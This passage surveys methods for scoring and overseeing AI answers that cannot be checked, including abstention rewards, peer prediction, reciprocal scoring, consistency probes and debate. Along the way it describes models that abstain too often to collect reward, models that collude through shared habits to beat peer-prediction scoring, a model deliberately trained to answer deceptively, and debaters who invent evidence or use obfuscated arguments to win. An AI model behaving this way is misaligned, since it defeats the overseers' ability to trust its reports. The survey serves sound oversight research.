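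The reward explains why Granite ended up abstaining on every question. Before training, the model was right less than half the time, so answering everything at r = 0.3 would have earned it slightly less than zero per question, while abstaining on everything earned 0.3. A model can beat both policies only if it can tell which of its answers are more likely to be right.

A model may also never learn that abstaining can increase its reward. Before training, Granite said "I don't know" to only 0.03% of open-ended mathematics problems, and after training at r = −0.25 it never did. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, point out a related weakness in a common type of reinforcement learning, which compares several responses to the same question and reinforces those that score higher than the others. If the reward is 1 − t for a right answer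 and −t for a wrong one, raising the threshold t lowers both rewards by the same amount. This change cancels out when every response in the group is an answer, so the threshold affects training only if at least one response abstains.

Terven and colleagues used these rewards to train a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on trivia questions, stating the threshold in each question. Before this training, the model was told the threshold and gave about 45 right and 34 wrong answers per 100 questions. The best of their four training variants gave about 21 right and 6 wrong, which raised the score from well below zero to slightly above it. But the model hardly used the stated threshold. When the threshold rose from 0.65 to 0.85, the share of questions the model answered fell by only about two percentage points. A control variant, whose training reward ignored the stated threshold, responded just as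 much to the change.

The researchers got better results with less training by leaving the original model alone and training a separate selector to estimate the probability that each of the model's answers was right. The system showed an answer only if that probability was above the threshold. This gave about 26 right and 4 wrong answers per 100 questions. Training all three runs of the selector took less than two hours, compared with almost 24 hours for the twelve reinforcement learning runs. But on a second set of factual questions, the selector and all four trained models scored below zero, so abstaining on every question would have been better. The selector did not recognise good answers well enough when the questions came from a new source.

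### Files with no outcome to score against

All these rewards depend on y, which records whether the answer was right. Nobody knows y for the 300 undecided files, so nobody can calculate the reward for "A, 60%". The supervisor still has several options, and each can go wrong in a different way.

The easiest option is to leave those files out and hope that the model generalises. But a careful reader is always right about the 700 clear files, so answering "100%" gets the highest reward on every one of them, and the model never practises expressing doubt. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) shows how badly this can turn out. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on a mixture of answerable questions and clear questions that couldn't be answered from the information given, such as one that asked for x² + y without defining y. The trained model declined 68.1% of unanswerable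 test questions. A version trained without the unanswerable questions declined only 4.4%, fewer than the 9.4% the original model declined.

The supervisor can do better by adding files that lack the decisive evidence but have a known outcome. Damani and colleagues did this by removing key paragraphs while keeping the answers. The hospital could use files from the other hospital, where tissue tests settled the diagnosis, or delete the decisive passages from some of its own clear files. But if half of the patients with clear files had A, deletion will teach the model to give A a 50% chance when the decisive evidence is missing, while the right figure for the undecided files is 60%. The model may also learn to recognise signs of deletion instead of a real lack of evidence.

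Another option is to use the frequency in a group as the target. The average RLCR reward for an answer that is right in a share r of similar cases is

r² − (q − r)².

The supervisor knows r for the undecided files, which is 0.6 for "A" and 0.4 for "B", and can give each answer its average reward without knowing what any patient had. "A, 60%" then earns 0.36 and "A, 100%" earns 0.20, the same as they would average with the true outcomes. Damani and colleagues mention that Lin, Hilton and Evans used a similar target in 2022, when they fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence and trained it to match empirical accuracy.

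This method depends on correct grouping. If somebody mistakenly puts a clear file in the undecided group and the model correctly reads it as B, "B, 100%" earns 0.16 − 0.36 = −0.20, while "A, 60%" earns 0.36. Training then punishes the model for reading the file correctly. Training also discourages the use of partial clues. If half the group has a 90% probability of A and half has 30%, a model that reports 90% on the first half earns 0.27 instead of 0.36 and learns to ignore the clue. The frequency may also be wrong for this hospital. If only 45% of its undecided patients had A, the model will learn to favour the less likely infection, and the training results won't show the mistake.

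The supervisor could instead reward abstention directly, by paying for "I don't know" on every file that someone has marked as undecidable. No outcome is necessary, but the model can then earn the reward by abstaining too often. Suppose an abstention earns 1 point on an unanswerable question and costs k points on an answerable one. Let u be the probability that the question is unanswerable, and a the model's chance of answering correctly if it isn't. Abstaining pays when

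u / (1 − u) > a + k.

With no penalty (k = 0), a model with a 90% chance of answering correctly should abstain once u exceeds 47%. If its chance is only 10%, it should abstain once u exceeds 9%. The model therefore learns to call difficult questions unanswerable, the confusion the supervisor most needs to avoid. Setting k = 1 raises the two thresholds to 66% and 52%.

Liang and colleagues tested different values of the penalty, k. Without a penalty, their model declined 82.4% of the unanswerable questions but also 36.2% of the answerable ones, and it answered only 46.1% of the answerable ones correctly. With a penalty of 1, it declined 68.1% of the unanswerable questions and 20.4% of the answerable ones, and its accuracy on the answerable ones rose to 57.2%. That was still below the 67.5% accuracy of the version trained without any unanswerable questions. In the archive, declining 36.2% of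 the clear files would leave about 250 patients without an answer that their records contain.

Even a model that abstains on exactly the right files leaves out the 60% estimate. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model should say "not enough information" with full confidence or give a speculative answer with low confidence and point out what is missing. For the archive, the second is better because the probability is useful to anyone planning follow-up care. But the RLCR reward would favor the first if the supervisor marked "not enough information" as correct. On an undecided file, "Not enough information, 100%" would earn 1 point, while "A, 60%" would earn 0.36 on average.

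The supervisor can also reward the model for correctly explaining why a question can't be answered. On unanswerable questions, Liang and colleagues gave 0.3 points for abstaining and another 0.7 if the model identified what was missing. A small language model checked whether this explanation matched a reference written by a larger one. The trained model gave a correct explanation for 55.1% of the unanswerable questions, or about four in five of those it declined to answer.

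Much of that success came from worked examples the model studied before reinforcement learning. Without them, it declined almost as many unanswerable questions (65.1%) but explained only 8.5% correctly, so a model can learn to abstain without being able to identify what is missing. Keeping the examples but removing the 0.7 points for explanations lowered the share of correct explanations only from 55.1% to 50.2%.

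In the archive, the main danger is that the model learns a stock phrase. All 300 undecided files have the same explanation, which is that the record fits both infections and the tissue is gone. A model that memorises this explanation gets the full reward without reading anything, and may start using it on clear files. The hospital could discourage this by rewarding the model for describing the evidence in every file. On a clear file, the model would have to quote the passage that settles the diagnosis. On an undecided one, it would have to list the findings that bear on A and B. These findings differ from patient to patient, and a person can check them against the record.

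An AI can list the findings accurately and still give a wrong probability, so the hospital would do best to reward both an accurate account and a probability close to the group frequency. It can do this only because somebody tested similar patients elsewhere. Nobody has a comparable group for a question such as whether the feathers of *Sinosauropteryx* changed colour as the animal grew. For such a question, a supervisor can still reward an accurate account of the evidence, but must either leave the probability unscored or compare it with reports from other people or models.

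## Scoring answers that will never be checked

When nobody will ever learn the outcome, a supervisor can still compare one report with another. The crudest method is to pay two reporters whenever they agree. This discourages honesty, because a reporter who has seen something unusual expects the other not to have seen it.

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, give an example with product reviews. A product is equally likely to be good or bad. Buyers have a pleasant experience 85% of the time if it is good and 45% if it is bad. A buyer who has an unpleasant experience should conclude that the product is probably bad, but the next buyer still has a 54% chance of a pleasant one. If a website pays her for agreeing with the next buyer, she can expect to earn more by falsely reporting a pleasant experience.

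### Peer prediction

Miller and colleagues' solution is to pay the buyer for how well her report predicts the other one, instead of for matching it.

1. The buyer reports only whether her experience was pleasant.
2. The website, which knows the percentages above, works out the probability that another buyer will report a pleasant experience. It is 71% if she reports a pleasant experience and 54% if she reports an unpleasant one.
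3. The website scores that probability against the other buyer's actual report, using a proper scoring rule such as the logarithm.

If her experience was unpleasant and the other buyer is honest, the truth earns her an average of

0.54 ln 0.54 + 0.46 ln 0.46 = −0.69,

while a lie earns

0.54 ln 0.71 + 0.46 ln 0.29 = −0.75.

This works because a buyer expects the highest payment from a proper scoring rule when the website uses the probability she believes, and reporting honestly makes the website use that probability. The buyers and the website must agree on the percentages, and the buyers' experiences must be independent of one another for a given product quality.

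The other buyers must also be honest. Suppose they all report a pleasant experience whatever happened. Each then scores ln 0.71 = −0.34, which is better than the average of −0.63 when everyone tells the truth. A lone honest buyer with a bad experience would score ln 0.54 = −0.62, so the uninformative convention is stable. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes such conventions as a persistent problem. The most common remedy compares reports across many similar tasks and makes identical reports score lower than informative ones.

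### Surprisingly common answers

The website in that example had to know how buyers' experiences depend on quality. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum of 2004 removes this requirement by asking each person for an answer and a prediction of how everyone else will answer. An answer earns

ln (actual share / predicted share),

where the predicted share is the geometric average of everyone's predictions. A separate score rewards accurate predictions. Honesty is an equilibrium if there are many respondents with a common prior, meaning that they would hold the same beliefs if they had the same information. Anyone who holds an opinion has one more reason than other people to think it common, and should therefore expect the group to underestimate it.

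Suppose 100 physicians read a file that contains a nurse's shorthand. The 35 who can read it answer "B" and, knowing that few colleagues can, predict that 30% will say "B". The other 65 answer "A" and predict 10% for "B". The average prediction for "B" is 0.1^0.65 × 0.3^0.35, or 14.7%, so

- "B" earns ln (0.35 / 0.147) = 0.87
- "A" earns ln (0.65 / 0.824) = −0.24.

A majority vote would have chosen "A". The serum favours the better-informed minority, although the supervisor can't read shorthand either.

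Now suppose the nurse's marks mean nothing, and the 35 physicians learned a false rule about them from an old textbook that few colleagues have read. Their answers and predictions could be the same as before, in which case the scores would be too. On an undecidable file where 60% of physicians say "A", 40% say "B" and everyone predicts that split, both answers earn zero. This is sensible, but it depends on the physicians having no shared theory about such files.

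MIT's *Bayesian Truth Serum* page lists medical diagnosis among the current applications, along with chess, artistic judgements and political forecasts.

### Forecasting human extinction

Ordinary scoring is useless for forecasts of human extinction, because they take so long to resolve and can be scored only if humanity survives. Under the quadratic loss (q − y)², q is the forecast probability and y is 1 if extinction occurs and 0 if it doesn't, so any loss that can be scored equals q². A forecaster who cares about the score should therefore report 0%, whatever she believes.

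*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, proposes reciprocal scoring for questions whose answers will never be checked. In the method described in *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021), an organiser recruits forecasters with strong records, divides them into two independent teams, and pays each person more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median. The hope is that each forecaster's best way to predict what a careful team will conclude is to make a careful estimate of their own.

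A forecaster who is scored against another team's median has a reason to report a number she doesn't believe if she expects that team to be wrong. Suppose she puts the probability of extinction this century at 10% but expects the other team's median to be 3%. If the penalty is the squared distance between her answer and that median, her expected penalty for reporting 3% comes only from her uncertainty about the median. Reporting 10% adds 49 squared percentage points.

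Karger and colleagues illustrate a different weakness with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if all three give the same number. They would say 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, and 500 million after serious modelling. Agreement on any of these is stable, because anyone who gives a different number loses the prize. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always works hard, and everyone expects hard work to lead to the same number, only 500 million remains stable, whether or not it is true.

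The method also discourages people from using information they expect the other team to lack, such as an untranslated article in an uncommon language. Larger teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.5%.

In a randomized experiment, reciprocal scoring produced forecasts about as accurate as those from a proper scoring rule, and both were more accurate than those of a control group with no incentive for accuracy. The researchers could measure accuracy because the questions had outcomes to check against. The result supports the claim that people work carefully when they have to predict the answers of careful colleagues, but it doesn't show that their shared estimate is accurate on a question like extinction, for which nobody has a track record.

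Karger and colleagues also asked leading forecasters how 13 American policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. These answers are unknowable in a different way, because nobody can count the deaths that would have occurred under other policies. The forecasters converged on recommendations that the researchers judge sound in hindsight.

### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan and colleagues score forecasts against a later forecast by someone who has seen more. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all earlier reports and add their own. After each report, the market closes with a fixed probability. If p was the previous forecast, q is the new one and r is the last one before closing, the new forecaster earns

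r ln (q / p) + (1 − r) ln [(1 − q) / (1 − p)].

Suppose the previous forecast was 50% and the final one is 70%. A forecaster who reports 70% earns 0.082, one who reports 60% earns 0.061, and one who reports 90% loses 0.071. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee instead, because they could otherwise profit by misleading the person whose forecast settles the market.

Honest reporting is an equilibrium if forecasters are rational, share a common prior, and have evidence that is independent given the true answer. With enough independent evidence, the final forecast becomes a reasonable stand-in for the truth. But no further evidence arrives on an undecidable file, so once a forecaster who knows the base rate moves the market from 50% to 60%, later forecasters can only repeat that figure.

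The survey *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) considers the name "market" misleading for a mechanism to which forecasters report in sequence without trading with one another. It is also sceptical of ordinary markets that settle at their own final price. It discusses a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which the organisers settled at its final price because the replications were taking too long. The market's forecasts were right about 75% of the outcomes, but the traders had expected to be paid according to the real results, so this is no evidence that a market works when traders know that no result is coming.

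### Peer prediction for language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, presented at the ICLR conference, use peer prediction to score and train language models. Several models answer the same question, and a separate, often much smaller model called the expert estimates how probable each answer is. A model earns

ln P(other answer | its answer) − ln P(other answer).

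If the expert raises its probability for Bob's answer from 20% to 50% after reading Alice's, Alice scores ln(50/20) = 0.92. If the expert instead lowers it to 10%, she scores ln(10/20) = −0.69.

The idea is that someone who knows more can predict the mistakes of people who know less. In a talk on the work, Qiu and colleagues used a puzzle about a circle of radius 1 that rolls once around a circle of radius 3. Most people think it turns three times, but it turns four. Someone who knows this can guess that others will say three, while someone who believes the answer is three has no reason to expect four. (The puzzle appeared in the American SAT exam in 1982, and the examiners got it wrong.)

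Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models share a prior, honest, informative answers form an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives higher scores. When priors differ, honesty is still approximately stable if the group of models is large and varied enough.

Researchers tested peer prediction on 37,079 questions from 85 domains. After training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to give deceptive answers, they trained it again to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert model used for scoring had only 135 million parameters. Training on the judgements of a 7-billion-parameter model worked less well. Models that judged answers directly did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, whereas peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times larger than the expert.

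The scores were less reliable outside subjects with structured reasoning. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities. In general knowledge it was −0.56, so higher scores went with lower accuracy. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the models' priors differ more outside science and mathematics.

Whether honest answers scored higher also depended on how many models in the group were deceptive. With four models and a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest answers scored higher than deceptive ones when one model was deceptive, but lower when two or three were. With a much weaker expert, honest answers still scored higher when two models were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were. Qiu and colleagues leave open how to protect against collusion.

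The researchers used only test questions that had correct answers, and they withheld those answers from the scoring. The models' answers could therefore be similar because they were true. When a file is undecidable, any similarity between the answers must have another cause.

### What the reporters have in common

Comparing models' reports on an undecidable file only processes what is already in the file, so it cannot add information about the infection. A score calculated from those reports therefore cannot be higher on average for the right infection than for a wrong one, however many models take part.

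These methods can at best reveal the probability that the reporters all believe. If they all know that 60% of such patients had A, reciprocal scoring and the self-resolving market can both settle on 60%. If they all mistakenly believe that 90% had A, both can settle on 90% just as easily. In a market that opens at 50%, the first forecaster to report the shared figure scores 0.020 in the well-informed group and 0.368 in the mistaken one. The mistaken forecaster scores 18 times as much because she moved the market's estimate further, and no later forecaster has a reason to move it back.

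Models can also share a habit that has nothing to do with medicine. Suppose that, on undecidable files, they all answer "certainly A" when the file number is odd and "certainly B" when it is even. An expert that hasn't noticed this pattern gives each answer a 50% probability at first. If it has learned that the models always agree, it reads one model's answer and raises the probability that another model gave the same answer to 100%. The model whose answer it read scores ln 2 = 0.69. Models that honestly report 60% on every file score zero, because the expert could already predict that report.

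Qiu and colleagues' theorem doesn't exclude this, because it covers only cases where a dishonest model alters its own answer, not cases where it coordinates with others through some unrelated feature of the question. The models also aren't being dishonest if the habit is an accident of training.

Several measurements suggest that language models share many such tendencies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, they did so 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed.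 A supervisor who replaces weak reporters with strong ones may therefore end up with less independent reporters.

The benchmark *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) found even more agreement. Models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right.

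Some of this agreement comes from the questions. Examiners write wrong options to be tempting, so people who answer wrongly would also choose the same ones more often than chance. The comparison with random choice therefore overstates how much of the agreement is peculiar to language models, but a shared mistake affects a scoring rule the same way whether or not it is peculiar to them.

Forecasting is closer to the archive's problem, because part of the outcome is unpredictable. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. It cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. If the three models' errors are equally large, averaging their forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only 15%. At a correlation of 0.2, the reduction would be 53%.

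Even perfect forecasters would have correlated errors, since they would all give a 30% chance to an event with that probability, and all be too low when it happened. The comparison with humans is rough because the human figures come from earlier research. Still, three models whose forecasts agree this closely provide little more evidence than one.

### Ruling options out

Specialists can sometimes provide information about the patient that doesn't depend on agreement. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* estimates a model's accuracy from experts who can each recognise only one of K possible answers. For each question, the supervisor asks a randomly chosen expert whether the answer belongs to that expert's field. A "no" rules out one option, and the supervisor records whether the model avoided it.

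If the excluded option is equally likely to be any of the wrong ones, a wrong answer coincides with it once in K − 1 times. So if A is the model's accuracy and q is the share of questions on which it avoided the excluded option,

1 − q = (1 − A) / (K − 1), which gives A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

With four options, a model that avoids the excluded one 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%. The correction is so large because avoiding an excluded option is much easier than being right. The correction also makes the estimate noisier. At 70% accuracy, the supervisor needs 1 + 2/0.7, or about 3.9, exclusions to match the precision of one full label.

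The calculation fails on the undecidable files. Suppose the options are A, B, malaria and typhoid. The malaria and typhoid specialists can rule out their own diseases, but the specialists in A and B have to say they can't tell. Only malaria and typhoid are ever excluded, so a model that always answers "A" avoids the excluded option every time. The formula gives it an accuracy of 100%, but its true accuracy is 60%.

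The exclusions are still useful because a supervisor can use them to penalise a model that gives malaria any substantial probability, without relying on other models' answers. But a model passes this check whether it divides the probability between A and B 60/40, 90/10 or 50/50.

### Consistent and wrong

A supervisor can also compare a model's reports with each other. The probabilities of a statement and its negation must sum to 100%. If a model gives "this patient had A" 90% and "this patient did not have A" 30%, the supervisor can tell that at least one of the figures is wrong without knowing which infection the patient had. "A with a rash" also can't be more probable than "A".

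Passing such tests proves much less than failing them does. A model that has swapped the names of the two infections could pass while being wrong about all 700 clear files. It would output "certainly B" for every clear case of A, "certainly A" for every clear case of B, and "40% A" for the undecidable files. Each pair of probabilities would still sum to 100%, and its descriptions of symptoms and treatments could fit its mistake. More generally, if a set of probabilities passes the negation test, replacing every p by 1 − p gives another set that passes.

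Contrast-consistent search, which Collin Burns and co-authors introduced in 2022, uses this test to look for a model's own view of the truth without any labels. It trains a probe on the model's activations when a statement is followed by "yes" and when it is followed by "no". If the probe turns these into the probabilities p₊ and p₋, training minimises

[p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term enforces consistency. A probe could satisfy it by always answering 50%, so the second term rewards confidence. But the second term also penalises justified doubt. On an undecidable file, an honest 60% and 40% has a loss of 0.16, while "certainly A" and "certainly B" both have a loss of zero.

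The formula also doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". When Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this and related methods in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, they chose the direction that gave the better ranking against known answers. A supervisor without any known answers would have to find the direction some other way.

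Many features of a text besides truth satisfy the consistency test, and a method may detect whichever is most prominent in the model. When Canavan and colleagues added a sentence in which a professor endorsed one of two solutions to an arithmetic problem, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. When they asked whether political statements were factually correct, all but one type of method sorted the statements more by political leaning than by whether they were true.

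### Arithmetic mixed with politics

Canavan and colleagues also tested whether these methods express less confidence when a question has no answer. They mixed proposed solutions to school arithmetic problems, which were either right or wrong, with normative political claims, such as that the law should treat the right to bear arms as a fundamental part of personal liberty. They took the political claims from a collection of liberal and conservative statements and had GPT-4o mini rewrite them to remove anything people could objectively mark as correct or incorrect.

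The model was Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, before training to follow instructions, and it had to respond without reasoning first. Each method gave every claim a truth score. Some methods took the score from the model's probabilities for words such as "true" and "false", either with no examples in the prompt or with examples the model had labelled over several rounds. Others used probes, including contrast-consistent search, a probe trained on easy comparisons of numbers, and combinations of many probes. A good method would give right solutions very high scores, wrong solutions very low scores, and political claims scores in between.

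Two measures were necessary. AUROC, the same ranking measure as the AUC used for probes earlier, showed how well the scores separated right solutions from wrong ones. Relative confidence showed how much of the spread in all the scores came from the arithmetic:

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²].

G stands for the arithmetic scores, P for the political ones, and μ for the average of each. If half the arithmetic scores are +1, for right solutions, and half are −1, for wrong ones, then relative confidence is 100% when every political claim scores 0. Relative confidence falls to 80% when half the political claims score +0.5 and half −0.5, and to 50% when half score +1 and half −1, like the arithmetic scores.

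Some methods ranked the solutions fairly well, with an AUROC above 0.8. But relative confidence was below 60% for every method that worked without labels for the target claims. When the two averages are equal, 60% means that the political scores have two-thirds of the variance of the arithmetic ones. The scores for claims about how the law should treat guns were therefore nearly as decisive as the scores for whether a sum was right.

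Relative confidence can also be low because the formula penalises a difference between the average arithmetic and political scores. If the arithmetic scores are +1 and −1 and every political claim scores 2, relative confidence is 33%, even though the political scores don't vary. Canavan and colleagues found something like this with contrast-consistent search, which mostly separated the claims by dataset. The method with self-labelled examples had a more worrying fault, because it ranked the arithmetic claims well but also gave confident scores to the political claims. A weighted combination of probes did less well on the arithmetic.

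A probe trained with full labels, including which claims were normative, performed well, so the model's activations contained enough information to treat the two kinds of claim differently, but the other methods didn't use it. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the difference between school arithmetic and political opinion is unusually easy to detect. A clear file and an undecidable one may differ by a single word. The results also come from a 2024 model that couldn't reason before responding, so newer models may do better.

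### Is 50% the right target for a normative claim?

The fully labelled probe learned to score normative claims at 0.5. If a method must score every claim on a single scale from "false" to "true", the middle is the least harmful place for them. Someone who acts only on scores above 0.9 or below 0.1 will ignore them, which is usually what a supervisor wants.

0.5 is harder to defend as a probability, because the figure depends on how the question divides up the options, as with the "severe" illness. It can also be absurd, since hardly anyone would call "hospitals should infect patients for entertainment" an even bet, whether or not they believe in moral facts.

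A supervisor who used 0.5 for every question whose answer can't be obtained would also teach the model to ignore the base rate on the undecidable files. A reader who saw "50%" couldn't tell whether the answer was unobtainable because a tissue sample was missing or because people disagreed about values.

In the version of the test that put labelled examples in the prompt, Canavan and colleagues marked normative claims "indeterminate" instead. That seems the better target, because it reserves the probability scale for questions with factual answers. Somebody still has to decide which claims deserve the label, and the models' agreement on that would be no more reliable than their agreement about the infections.

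## What debate and other oversight methods do with such questions

Methods that score agreement ignore the reasons behind each report. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems argue before a judge (a person or a weaker model). Training rewards the side the judge believes. The hope is that false claims are easier to attack than to defend, so a judge who couldn't answer the question alone can still pick the right side.

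### Two debaters and one undecidable file

Suppose a patient's file fits conditions A and B equally well, and one debater has to argue for A and the other for B. The first points to the rash, and the second replies that B causes the same rash. They can go through the whole record this way, and each point either of them makes will be correct.

If the judge must name a winner and knows that 60% of such patients had A, the best verdict is always "A". The debater assigned to A then wins whatever it argues, so it learns nothing from training. If the judge can be swayed, the reward goes to the more persuasive debater. An accurate reading of the file favours neither side, so a debater gains an advantage by exaggerating or inventing findings.

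*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a paper on training with feedback from AI judges, instructs the judge to decide whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice wins if it is, and Bob wins if it isn't. These instructions suit mathematics problems but leave the judge no verdict for a question that the evidence doesn't settle.

Adding "unsettled" as a draw would reward debaters for confusing the judge. If a win earns 1 point, a loss costs 1 and a draw earns 0, a debater on the wrong side of a clear file can score 0 instead of -1 by confusing the judge enough to get a draw. It is better to make "unsettled" a position that a debater can defend and lose. Each debater could state a probability of A, the judge could state one after hearing the arguments, and the debater with the closer figure would win. If the judge ends at 60%, an opponent can at best tie with a debater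 who said 60%. On a clear file, a debater who said 60% would lose to an opponent who quotes the decisive passage.

The honest position wins only if the judge ends at 60%. The judge therefore needs a way to check the base rate, for instance in the other hospital's records. Otherwise two equally good speeches suggest 50%, and a debater who said 50% wins. The judge also has to look up quotations, because an invented laboratory result would refute "60%" as effectively as a real one. Finally, the debaters have to read the file well enough, because if neither can read the nurse's shorthand, "60%" wins even when the file proves the patient had B.

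Some evidence suggests that checking matters this much. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied a version of debate in which one model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem and a critic can agree or disagree. The judge did better with the critic than with the proposer alone in three of five pairings of models, mostly because it accepted fewer wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge checked less once a critic was involved. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

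Their condition can't hold for the answer "A" on an undecidable file, because the best possible critic is right 60% of the time, and so is a judge who ignores the critic. It can hold for the answer "the file doesn't settle it", because a critic that reads more carefully than the judge may find a decisive passage, which the judge can then check. In their experiments, a single critique did about as well as a full exchange of rebuttals, so the hospital might not need a long debate.

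### Judges who already have an opinion

All of this assumes that the judge follows the evidence. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested how far debate can move judges who start with a mistaken belief. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, on little-known scientific and technological subjects. About half the judges began with the wrong general view of the subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for their assigned statements.

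Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one assigned answer, accuracy didn't improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after). A supervisor who used the debate verdicts as rewards would still have rewarded the false statement in about 42% of cases. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

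Judges are harder to correct when they know the model's answer. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies. In the first, 192 people answered difficult questions about law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban after talking to a language model. They knew the model was usually but not always right. The model was right 75% of the time, and the people who consulted it were right 71%.

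Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They moved less towards the model's answer and were more often right when it was wrong, though their overall accuracy was not significantly better. Their stated probabilities were slightly worse, with an average Brier score of 0.376 against 0.329 for the others. Recchia and colleagues suggest that the others scored better because they trusted the model more, which helps when a model is right three times out of four.

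The second study gave 106 freelancers more time. Each saw GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes per question researching online. Afterward, they were more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. A $15 bonus for each correct answer, offered to the later participants, didn't prevent this, and neither did a list of research questions that the model had written to help people check its answer. Ten people who worked without AI answered 73% correctly, about as well as the rest.

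Undecidable files are an easy place to make this mistake, because every finding in them fits whatever the reader already believes. Suppose a physician sees the model's "A" and then reads four findings that fit both infections equally well. None should change the odds of 1.5 to 1. If she treats each as favouring A by 1.5 to 1 because it is what A would cause, her odds become

1.5 × 1.5⁴ ≈ 7.6,

or 88%. The hospital could ask for her probability before showing her the model's answer, and have her write down how well each finding fits B. That may not be enough, since Recchia and colleagues point out that judges can often guess what a model would answer.

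### Splitting the question

A judge may not have time to read a whole file, even with two debaters pointing out the important parts. In recursive debate, one debater splits its claim into smaller ones and the other chooses which to challenge. They repeat this until the remaining claim is small enough for a person to check.

A dishonest debater can exploit the splitting. Suppose it claims that a huge number is prime when the number is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number has a factor, but nobody can find the factor in a reasonable time. The debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Its opponent knows that one of these claims is false but not which one, so it will probably challenge the wrong one and lose. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

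In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), the latest version of a 2025 proposal, the opponent only has to estimate how probable each smaller claim is, instead of having to find the flaw.

1. The prover answers "yes" or "no" to the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the right answer is "yes". A random draw with that probability produces a "yes" or "no", and the prover earns a small reward if its answer matches the draw.
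2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a joint probability distribution for the subclaims, which states how probable each combination of true and false is.
4. A random draw from that distribution makes each subclaim true or false, and a fixed rule works out whether the current claim would follow. The prover earns a reward if the estimator's earlier probability was off in the direction it named, and loses if it was off in the other direction.
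5. The prover picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and the process returns to step 2.
6. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and this judgement takes the place of the random draw.

The reward in each round is

rᵏ · a · (z − p).

Here p is the estimator's probability for the current claim, and z is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if false. The prover's accusation, a, is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The number k counts down to zero and r is normally below 1, so later rounds matter more. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

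In the prime number example, exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor, and the estimator can treat each range as equally likely to be the one. It therefore gives each claim of "no factor here" a probability of 90%. If the prover picks a range at random and answers "too low", it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once. Its average gain is zero, so it can't profit from a flaw that neither side can find.

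Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if an honest prover in this game can answer every subclaim and its argument is stable, it can get an average reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the number of times the claim is split. They also prove that for any prover, there is an estimator that needs only moderately more computation and limits the prover's average reward to about 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the share of questions the prover answers correctly, so lying lowers the prover's reward.

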